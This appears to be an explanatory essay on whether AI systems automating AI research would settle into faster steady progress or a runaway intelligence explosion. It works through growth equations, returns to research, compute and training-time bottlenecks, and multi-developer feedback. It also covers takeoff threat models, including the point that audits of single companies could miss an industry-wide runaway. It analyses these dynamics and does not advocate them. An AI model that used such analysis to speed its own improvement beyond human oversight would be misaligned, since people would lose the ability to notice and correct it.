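# Whether AI Acceleration of Research Can Make Slow AI Progress Unstable

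## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. A mild form is already under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. Such help plausibly speeds up research somewhat, but it is much harder to say what that speed-up will lead to.

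Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do the same work ten times faster. AI progress might become ten times faster and stay at that pace. It might instead settle at two or three times the old pace, because research also needs chips and time for experiments to run. Or each improved system might shorten the work on its successor so much that progress keeps speeding up, even though nobody adds chips or staff.

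Chan and colleagues argue for a large effect by considering the reverse case, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This is plausible, and it shows that researchers matter, but it doesn't show how much a tenfold increase would speed up progress. With a tenth of its researchers, a company would leave many of its chips idle for lack of experiments to run, but with ten times as many, the researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

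### What goes into AI progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) diagrams the inputs that determine what a model can do: the computing power used to train it (training compute), the data, and the algorithms. Economists summarize the algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, written A. If A doubles, a given capability requires half as much training compute. According to an estimate in the paper, better algorithms alone let a developer in 2026 match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about one seven-hundredth of the training compute originally used.

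Better algorithms come from research effort, which combines human work, AI work and experimental compute. Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas, excluding the large final training runs. AI systems doing research also need computing power to run, so a company that runs more of them on a fixed stock of chips has less left for experiments.

Better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same chips, the more capable model does more research, and that research yields better algorithms. But each discovery in this loop also changes how hard the next one is. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because the easy ideas were found first. The AI loop can sustain acceleration only if its gains in research more than offset this rising difficulty. It can also hit a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output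 however abundant the other inputs become.

Feedback loops can also involve chips. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, distinguishes three loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots manufacture more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. A new chip design takes many months to reach data centres in quantity, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Most of the argument about sudden acceleration concerns software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once.

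### Faster, more numerous, better

AI systems could surpass human researchers in serial speed, in number and in the quality of their ideas. People often treat all three as "more research", though different obstacles limit each one.

Serial speed is how quickly one system gets through a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Higher serial speed shortens the time it takes to find a bug or work out a proof, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that needs three weeks on the available chips. Forethought reports a guess, from interviews about chip design, that a specialised AI designer thinking 100 times as fast as people might speed up hardware progress by a factor of two to four. If that guess is right, a large gain in thinking speed would produce a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. Uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output, can be far larger than the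 factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up.

A company with an expert-level AI system could run many copies of it at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. This assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that the company would use its computing power for research. Even then, 20 million researchers would not be 20 million times as useful as one, because they would duplicate each other's work and some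 problems have to be solved in order.

Researcher quality may matter most and is the hardest to measure. A researcher with better judgement picks the experiment worth running and skips nine others, which saves chips that extra copies would use. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, as Chan and colleagues remark. If so, a head count understates what a more capable generation of AI adds and overstates what millions of copies of a mediocre system could do.

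### A jump, a faster pace and a rising pace

Four hypothetical companies start with the same algorithmic efficiency, set at 1. The first continues at the old pace, doubling its efficiency every year. The others get some benefit from AI.

| Company | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace (doubles yearly) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One-time fourfold gain in year 1, then the old pace | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
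| Faster steady pace (quadruples yearly) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Rising pace (×2, then ×4, ×8, ×16) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |

The company with the one-time gain grows eightfold in its first year, faster than the company that quadruples every year, and then returns to doubling. The company with the rising pace is only level with the unchanged company after one year, but it catches the one that quadruples after three years and is four times as large after four. A large speed-up over a short period is therefore weak evidence about which row applies. For this reason, Forethought treats the initial speed-up from automation and any later acceleration as separate quantities. It cites estimates of the initial speed-up in software that range from 2 to 20 times the earlier pace. It calls these estimates very speculative, and none of them settles how much acceleration would follow.

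The rows correspond to regimes of AI progress. In a slow-progress regime, AI improves at a roughly steady rate, determined mainly by human researchers and growth in computing power. In an intermediate regime, progress is faster than people alone would produce, but its growth rate does not keep rising by itself. In a runaway regime, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even when computing power, human labour and every other outside input stay fixed. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when better algorithms alone drive it.

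The condition about outside inputs matters because AI companies have been buying more chips every year. If progress accelerates because spending did, that is not evidence of a runaway loop. Testing for such a loop means asking what would happen to the growth rate if the purchases stopped.

A regime is stable if its growth rate returns to its former value after a disturbance. Suppose a new coding tool suddenly doubles a company's rate of discovery. In a stable regime, the researchers soon use up the discoveries that the tool put within reach, and the growth rate falls back, though the company remains further ahead than it would have been without the tool. In an unstable regime, the extra discoveries produce a better tool, which produces more discoveries than the first one did, and the growth rate moves further and further from its former value. An intermediate regime can be stable even at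 several times the human pace, so the slow regime could give way to a faster stable one without runaway growth.

Some of the disagreement here comes from differing definitions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include progress that only speeds up by some multiple, and even gains that soon die out. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that produces years of advances in months or less. If AI progress accelerated to twenty times its present rate and then met a physical limit, it would count as an explosion only under Chan and colleagues' definition. Self-sustaining acceleration is the more useful concept, partly because acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then stop.

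### Good and Solomonoff

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded, in the passage that Ord quotes, that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

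Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably", since diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the process. A simple example supports their objection. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is ten points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is five points better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total gain never passes twenty points. Good's premises establish that improvement can continue, but not how large each step is or how long it takes, and the outcome depends on both.

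Twenty years later, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) put numbers on a feedback loop that ran through hardware. Several thousand scientists and engineers were halving the cost of computing about every four years. Once artificial researchers equalled that community in capacity, Solomonoff reasoned, the workforce would have doubled and the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers for the same money, and they would bring the cost down even faster. He supposed that machines equal to the whole computer science community would one day cost 100 million dollars, and that a further ten million dollars would be spent on them each year. His equations then gave an infinite research community after about 11 years. With a tenth of the spending it took about 21 years, and any spending above zero eventually gave the same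 result.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that such results usually show that the equations have broken down, and instead expected a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. The more serious weakness is his assumption that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which costs fall, however far computing has already advanced, so ideas never become harder to find. He could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past" that new technologies would keep this going. Later models drop the assumption that ideas never become harder to find, but keep the core of his method. Ord points out that recent economic work also lets the amount of AI labour grow with the efficiency of computing, though the gains now come from better software, where Solomonoff's came from cheaper hardware.

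### How fast "slow" is now

"Slow" is relative, and the present pace is quick by most standards. The usual public measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI maintains. It combines the results of many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into a single score per model, so models can still be compared after the best ones have mastered any one test. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

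Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since then, while the scores of the leading models without this ability rose by 6 points a year. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to GPT-5's takes about 17 months at 14 points a year and would take 40 months at 6. In an earlier analysis that did not separate models by type, Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024.

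The public record shows one clear acceleration, followed by a nearly straight line. That resembles a shift to a faster but steady pace more than a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI links the timing to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), not to AI taking over research. The straightness is weak evidence, though, because Epoch fitted a straight line to only 13 record-holding models, and the scatter could obscure a gentle upward curve.

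The index's scale has no natural unit, so a steady gain in points need not mean a steady gain in algorithmic efficiency. The index scores only models that outsiders can test, so any acceleration inside a laboratory would show up in the index late.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released that month. Extending Epoch's trend line to 12 November 2026 gives a best score of 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. An undated chart by Globaia, drawn from Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174, which would be at the top of that range. But the same chart puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 122, while Epoch's September table puts it at 126. The scale probably shifted between the two editions, which may explain some of the frontier's apparent lead over the trend.

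## Theory: when a faster pace settles and when it runs away

Most recent models of AI speeding up its own development start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. For AI, the equation relates the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves to the amount of research labour and to the efficiency already reached:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

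A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, and L is the quantity of research labour. The other symbols are constants. δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, twice as many researchers make only 1.41 times as much progress. β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. A team of fixed size would raise A by the same percentage every year if β = 0, and by the same absolute amount, and so a shrinking percentage, if β = 1.

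### Research by people

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β). Growth in L pushes g up and growth in A pulls it down. If g_L is the growth rate of research labour, then

ġ/g = λ·g_L − β·g

The left side is the percentage rate at which the growth rate itself changes. It is zero when the two terms on the right cancel, and then

g = (λ/β)·g_L = r·g_L

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 0.8 and research labour doubles every year, A's growth rate settles at 0.8 doublings a year, or about 74% a year.

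If a lucky discovery pushes g above this level, β·g exceeds λ·g_L and g falls. If g drops below this level, it rises again. Human-driven progress is therefore stable for every positive value of β, even when r is above 1. Better algorithms don't produce more people, so as long as people do the research, r affects how fast progress is but not whether it runs away. A high r in the historical record is therefore compatible with decades of steady progress.

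*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a whole economy with a research sector. If returns diminish sufficiently and existing knowledge does not hinder discovery on balance, the economy converges to a single steady growth path from any positive starting levels of capital and knowledge. If existing knowledge hinders discovery strongly enough and old knowledge also becomes obsolete, the model can become unstable without running away. Knowledge overshoots and discovery nearly stops, then obsolescence shrinks the stock of knowledge until discovery becomes easy again, so the economy alternates between high and low innovation. The paper presents the parameter values behind its more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, so there is little reason to expect such cycles in AI.

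### Research by AI

Now let AI do all the research. The quantity of research labour becomes the compute available for running AI researchers, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

L = C·A

If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work. This treats efficiency in training a model and efficiency in running it as one quantity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) judges that the two have improved at roughly similar rates, which makes the simplification tolerable. Putting C·A in place of L gives

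Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and, by the same steps as before,

ġ/g = λ·g_C − (β−λ)·g

where g_C is the growth rate of compute. Compute has taken the place of human labour as the outside push. The brake has also weakened, from β to β − λ, because each gain in A now adds research labour as well as making the next idea harder to find. If β is larger than λ, r is below 1 and some brake remains. If β is smaller, r is above 1 and the brake becomes an accelerator. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

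With r below 1 and growing compute, the growth rate settles at

g* = r·g_C/(1−r)

As an invented illustration, suppose compute doubles once a year. A then doubles once a year at r = 0.5 and four times a year, a sixteenfold gain, at r = 0.8. If people had done the research instead and their number had doubled every year, A would have doubled 0.5 times a year at r = 0.5 and 0.8 times a year at r = 0.8. Replacing people with AI therefore multiplies the steady pace by two at r = 0.5 and by five at r = 0.8. Both cases are stable intermediate regimes.

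The formula's result is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. At r = 0.9, the same growth in compute would give nine doublings a year, a factor of 512. An error of 0.1 in an estimate of r therefore matters much more around 0.85 than around 0.5.

If r is below 1 and compute stays fixed, the push disappears and progress slows, though not necessarily quickly. Forethought gives the example of a developer whose software doubles in its first month after full automation, with r at 0.7 and no new chips. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Someone who saw only the first few months could reasonably call this an explosion.

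Forethought also has a toy model that illustrates the boundary. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and all the later doublings fit within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The first corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the second to about 1.7.

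So progress runs away when r is above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips. The infinity at eight months, like Solomonoff's, only marks where the model stops applying, and Forethought expects physical limits to bring r down eventually. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses human population as a historical example. The population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million to 400 million, and the following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Each doubling came sooner than the last because more people grew more food and found better ways of farming. World population growth has since slowed, so a feedback loop can accelerate growth for many centuries and still end.

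At r = 1, growth is exponential if compute is fixed. If compute grows, the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time.

All of these results concern the quantity of AI labour. Ord objects that a model in which A is efficiency describes a labour explosion and leaves out intelligence, since developers could also make each system a better researcher. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound. Forethought tries to include such improvements by counting a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much research output as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition makes r the right quantity for the question, but much harder to measure.

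### A constant speed advantage

Suppose a company already in the steady AI-driven regime finds a way to make its systems think ten times as fast on the same chips. Research labour becomes 10·C·A. The constant 10 can be absorbed into δ, so it drops out of the equation for ġ/g. The growth rate jumps, but g* is unchanged, so the growth rate must fall back to it.

If compute doubles every year and λ is 1, the growth rate starts at ten times its old value, then falls to 1.8 times after one year and 1.3 times after two. But multiplying speed by ten has the same effect in the equation as multiplying compute by ten, which takes 3.3 years at one doubling a year, so the company ends up permanently 3.3 years ahead of where it would have been. That lead makes its algorithms ten times as efficient at r = 0.5 and, if no physical limit intervenes, ten thousand times as efficient at r = 0.8.

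Speed may be worth more than this, because one researcher thinking ten times as fast need not duplicate work the way ten slow researchers can. If speed escapes the penalty for duplication, the lead becomes 3.3 years divided by λ, or 6.6 years at λ = 0.5. The final growth rate is still g*. In Le Van and colleagues' model, too, more efficient research raises the level of output and changes the path towards the steady state but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

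Switching from human to AI researchers also causes this kind of jump if the company's chips can do far more research work than its staff did.

An advantage that grows with A can make progress run away even when r is below 1. Suppose each doubling of A makes every AI researcher 2^m times as productive, as well as doubling their number. Research labour is then C·A^(1+m), and progress runs away when r·(1+m) is above 1. At r = 0.8, this requires m to exceed 0.25, so each doubling of A would have to make every AI researcher about 19% more productive. That is a modest requirement, because better algorithms usually go into making more capable models. Stability therefore depends more on how much better each generation of AI is at research than the one before than on whether AI thinks ten or a thousand times faster than people.

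### The argument from exact balance

*Hard Takeoff* (2008), an influential blog post by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that progress is unlikely to settle at a pace people can follow. Natural selection was a roughly constant force that improved brains, and human brains were then a roughly constant force that improved technology. An AI that rewrites its own methods, however, can use each improvement to help make the next. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between collecting the interest on a bond, which gives a straight line, and reinvesting it, which compounds.

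He argues that once a chain of such effects feeds back into itself, it should either die out or grow explosively. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole". He applies the same argument to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that it would be very odd if this growth stayed exponential once the improving computers were doing the research themselves.

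The equation supports his view for a closed loop. With fixed compute, ġ/g equals −(β−λ)·g, so the growth rate stays constant only if β and λ are exactly equal. At r = 0.99 growth fades, and at r = 1.01 it runs away. Forethought agrees that an r of exactly 1 looks very unlikely.

As long as developers keep adding chips, however, AI development isn't a closed loop. Growth in compute provides a push that doesn't depend on A, so progress can settle at a steady rate for any r between 0 and 1, rather than at only a single value. The growth rate rises or falls until the brake matches the push. It settles at a higher level when r = 0.6 than when r = 0.5, and neither outcome needs fine-tuning. Growth under Moore's law could also stay exponential with computers doing the research, but at a faster rate.

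*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), a paper on growth theory, models a case of this sort for the whole economy. AI makes capital such as computers more important in research. Research then raises output, higher output pays for more capital, and the economy settles on a new path with permanently faster growth. The paper assumes diminishing returns to research inputs, which rules out an explosion from the outset. It shows that a faster steady regime is coherent, which is enough to answer the claim that a speedup must either fade or explode, but it can't show that such a regime is likely.

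Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post came close to this reply. One pointed out that an AI would depend on the human economy for some time, for instance to build its parts. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a soft takeoff unlikely when he also thought its course too complicated to calculate. Yudkowsky answered that one can be unsure of an asteroid's path and still know the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. This is a fair answer in general, but outside growth in compute changes the size of the keyhole, which here is the range of conditions that would produce a soft takeoff.

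Yudkowsky's better defence is a restatement he made in the same discussion. He argued that the human timescale is a narrow band, much as people can live in only a small part of the universe's range of temperatures, so an AI process will probably be much slower or much faster. The reply only partly answers this argument. If we arbitrarily set the limit of what people could follow at a thousandfold gain in efficiency each year, or ten doublings, and compute doubles yearly, then every r up to about 0.91 stays within the limit. Between 0.91 and 1, growth still settles, but at a pace too fast for people to follow. The keyhole is therefore wide, but that doesn't help much if the true value of r is close to 1.

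The reply also depends on compute growing for reasons outside the loop. If chip purchases stop, progress fades whenever r is below 1. If AI earns the money that buys the chips, compute growth becomes part of the loop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard models of research-driven growth generally explode once AI can replace human labour and output can be reinvested in more AI.

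Forethought suggests another way a balance could last. People might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed restrictions when COVID infections rose and lifted them when infections fell. In the equation, this would make δ or g_C fall whenever g rises, adding a brake that the technology itself lacks. This would work only if people noticed the acceleration in time and acted on it.

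### When AI does part of the research

The cases so far assume that people do either all of the research or none of it. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the cases in between. They draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and the rest stay fixed. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding up the loops gives the total effect of A on further discovery. Acceleration sustains itself if this total elasticity is above 1, because a 1% rise in A then increases the rate of discovery by more than 1%.

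Jones's original model has a single loop, in which existing efficiency makes new discoveries easier or harder. Its strength is 1−β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. AI adds the loop that runs through more capable models, which the authors call the core loop. The condition becomes

(1−β) + (effect of A on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on discovery) > 1

The core loop must therefore be stronger than β. Under full automation, if better algorithms increase only the number of AI researchers, the core loop has strength λ and the condition becomes r > 1.

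Suppose research is partly automated, so that a 1% rise in AI labour increases total research effort by s% and a 1% rise in human labour increases it by (1−s)%. The core loop then has strength s·λ, and progress runs away when s·r is above 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a company spends its research budget efficiently, s equals the share of that budget spent on running AI researchers, which the company could report.

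The table shows the steady pace, in doublings of A per year, when human labour and compute both double every year. The numbers are illustrative and follow from the formula r/(1−s·r).

| Returns to research | People only (s = 0) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | AI only (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 2.86 | 4 |
| r = 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 | runs away | runs away |

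Most of the gain comes at high values of s. At r = 0.8, going from no AI to s = 0.5 adds about half a doubling a year, while going from s = 0.9 to s = 1 adds more than one. At r = 1.2, a stable pace exists only while s is below 0.83. A company could automate most of its research, see a faster but steady pace throughout, and still be approaching the threshold.

The share s is also easy for outsiders to misjudge. If writing code was never what slowed the research, s may stay low even when AI systems write nearly all of a company's code. The relevant test is how much more the company would discover if it had more AI labour and everything else stayed the same.

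Cunningham and colleagues think these elasticities probably won't stay constant. They expect "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a time and then fails. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Chip-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

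Algorithms can also improve without AI becoming much more useful, because the loop needs only the capabilities that improve algorithms. If these advance quickly while a lack of hard-to-collect data holds back other skills, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. It would then be hard to infer from a runaway loop in AI research that progress was running away in everything AI does, or to infer from steady progress on ordinary tasks that no such loop had begun.

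### Crossing the threshold without noticing

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the same loop the way epidemiologists treat an infection. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the expression combining these terms is above 1, a small improvement causes a larger one in the next round, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects die away.

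If capability is measured as the logarithm of A, then a corresponds to λ and σ to β, and R becomes χ·r, which has the same form as the condition s·r for partial automation. Burtsev and Cunningham et al. derived their thresholds independently, which makes an error in the algebra less likely. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the assumptions, because the two models share many of them.

Burtsev also calculates how fast a disturbance grows once R passes 1. Just above that threshold, it grows very slowly. Suppose that rising difficulty alone would shrink a disturbance by 63% a year, that improvements take half a year to feed back into AI research, and that R is 1.05. By Burtsev's formula, a disturbance would then take about 21 years to double. Growth that slow wouldn't be noticeable on a chart of capabilities, so a straight line in a capability index, such as the one Epoch AI has found since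 late 2024, can't rule out that R has passed 1. A steep line can't establish that it has, because a large budget can also produce fast progress with R well below 1. Finding out would require measuring, over successive generations of models, how much each gain in AI research ability adds to the next.

In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute speeds up the brake and the feedback in equal proportion, so R stays the same. Yudkowsky, by contrast, likened an AI that suddenly acquires far more computing power to a pile of uranium, in which adding more uranium turns a fading chain reaction into a growing one. In Burtsev's model, more compute can push R past 1 only indirectly, for instance by raising χ if a shortage of chips for testing had kept good AI-generated ideas from reaching the next model.

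Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback under a fixed ceiling on what the current approach to AI can achieve. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many fields, halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

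| Feedback strength (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says that no data constrain the feedback strengths, so the dates are worth little as forecasts, but the pattern is more useful. With a feedback strength of 3, R rises barely above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet the wait between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to about 12. Most of that change can't be due to crossing the threshold, since a system whose R peaked at 0.99 would follow almost the same path. When progress has a ceiling, strong feedback just below the threshold and weak runaway just above it are nearly the same. There is a sharp line between stable and unstable regimes only in models where progress can go on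 indefinitely.

A group of developers can also cross the threshold when no member would cross it alone. Suppose a gain at either of two companies produces 0.7 as much again at the same company in the next round, and 0.4 as much at its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Alone, each company has a reproduction number of 0.7, and its improvements fade. Together, one unit of gains leads to 1.1 units in the next round and 1.21 in the round after that, so progress runs away.

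For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains multiply per round once their distribution among the developers has settled. In his scenarios, an open group of three developers, each below the threshold, gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. A more secretive group of three, with one developer starting exactly at the threshold, takes 6.1 years, even though the open group puts in 20% less research effort. These numbers are also invented. The result also assumes that a discovery passed to a rival adds to what the rival would have found anyway. Leading developers often find the same improvements within months of each other, and when they do, sharing adds less than it appears to. Still, an audit that examined one company at a time could find each of them stable even if the industry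 as a whole was not.

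## Theory: waiting time, scarce compute and tasks left to people

In the equations so far, research is a single quantity that AI can multiply without limit and that immediately produces better algorithms. In practice, training runs take months, experiments use chips, and some of the work may still need a person. Faster or more numerous AI systems may not be able to overcome these limits. Any of these limits could hold progress at a middle rate even when the returns to research, r, are above 1, or could only delay a runaway.

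### Waiting for training runs

Suppose a developer's research cycle takes six months, with three months of thinking and coding and three months of waiting for training runs. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 3.3 months, which is only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction w of the cycle and thinking becomes k times faster, then

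speed-up = 1 / (w + (1−w)/k)

and the speed-up never exceeds 1/w. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

Extra serial speed mainly shortens the cycle. Extra parallel copies shorten it less, because they duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers finish the thinking 3.2 times as fast, which makes the whole cycle 1.5 times as fast. Copies mainly increase the gain per cycle, because they can prepare more improvements for each training run.

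Ord's argument is about generation time, the time one turn of the feedback loop takes. The usual growth equations let every small improvement feed back immediately, but a better model can only help with research once it exists. Ord compares this delay to the one between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. The howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI development can last months.

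If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Ord proves that capability can grow towards a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. Cycles of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, all fit within one year, but cycles of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, take infinite time in total, so they never produce an asymptote. Extra copies can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly, however much they increase the gain per cycle.

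Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. Ord gives the example Ȧ = A·log A, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. Only a narrow band of cases behaves this way in continuous equations, but when cycles have a fixed length, it is the normal result of a strong feedback loop. Suppose each cycle takes three months and brings one and a half times as many doublings as the one before. If the first cycle brings one doubling, the first year brings about eight and the second about 41. This is self-sustaining acceleration because the growth rate keeps rising without any new chips or staff.

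In another outcome, which Ord considers quite plausible, AI shortens the cycle until it reaches some minimum length, and each cycle still multiplies capability by the same factor. Capability first grows exponentially at human speed, then at a rising rate as the cycle shortens, and then exponentially again at machine speed. That phase would be a lasting one, with growth levelling off only when capability nears some ceiling.

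That outcome depends on the gain per cycle staying constant, which a minimum cycle length doesn't guarantee. In the growth equation with fixed compute, the percentage gain per cycle rises when r is above 1 and falls when r is below 1. So when r is above 1, a minimum cycle length slows a runaway and prevents it from reaching infinity in finite time, but progress settles at a steady rate only if something else limits the gain per cycle.

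Chan and colleagues suggest that developers may also be able to reduce the waiting by improving the same model with further training after the main run, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach a given capability sooner. They found no direct evidence of how much either could help.

Suppose training takes 90 days and each cycle doubles algorithmic efficiency. The developer uses half of each doubling, a factor of about 1.4, to shorten the next run and the rest to make the model better. If the thinking takes no time, the first four runs last 90, 64, 45 and 32 days, and all later runs would fit within 307 days of the start. Ord's conditions for an asymptote would hold if each shorter cycle still brought a full doubling and runs could become arbitrarily short.

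Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around its own model, take only seconds. But they improve only a small part of the system, and their gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method takes decades.

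Even with a minimum length for training runs, progress could still be very fast. If runs in the example couldn't get shorter than a week, they would reach that limit after about ten months, and efficiency would then double every week. That pace would be stable, but people couldn't follow it. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year. In a July 2026 interview, he told Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

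### How a shortage of chips limits research

New ideas in AI need testing, and tests need chips. Economists describe such a combination of inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, L is thinking work by people or AI, and K is experimental compute. The weight a, which is unrelated to Burtsev's a, gives the importance of thinking relative to experiments. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 more of one can always make up for less of the other, though with diminishing effect. When ρ is below zero, each input limits how much the other can raise F.

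Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to examine how much AI labour could speed up software progress on a fixed stock of chips. With equal weights, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, so F approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32. With these values, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress more than 32 times as fast.

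The table gives the speed-up at other values of ρ, with equal weights and no new chips.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
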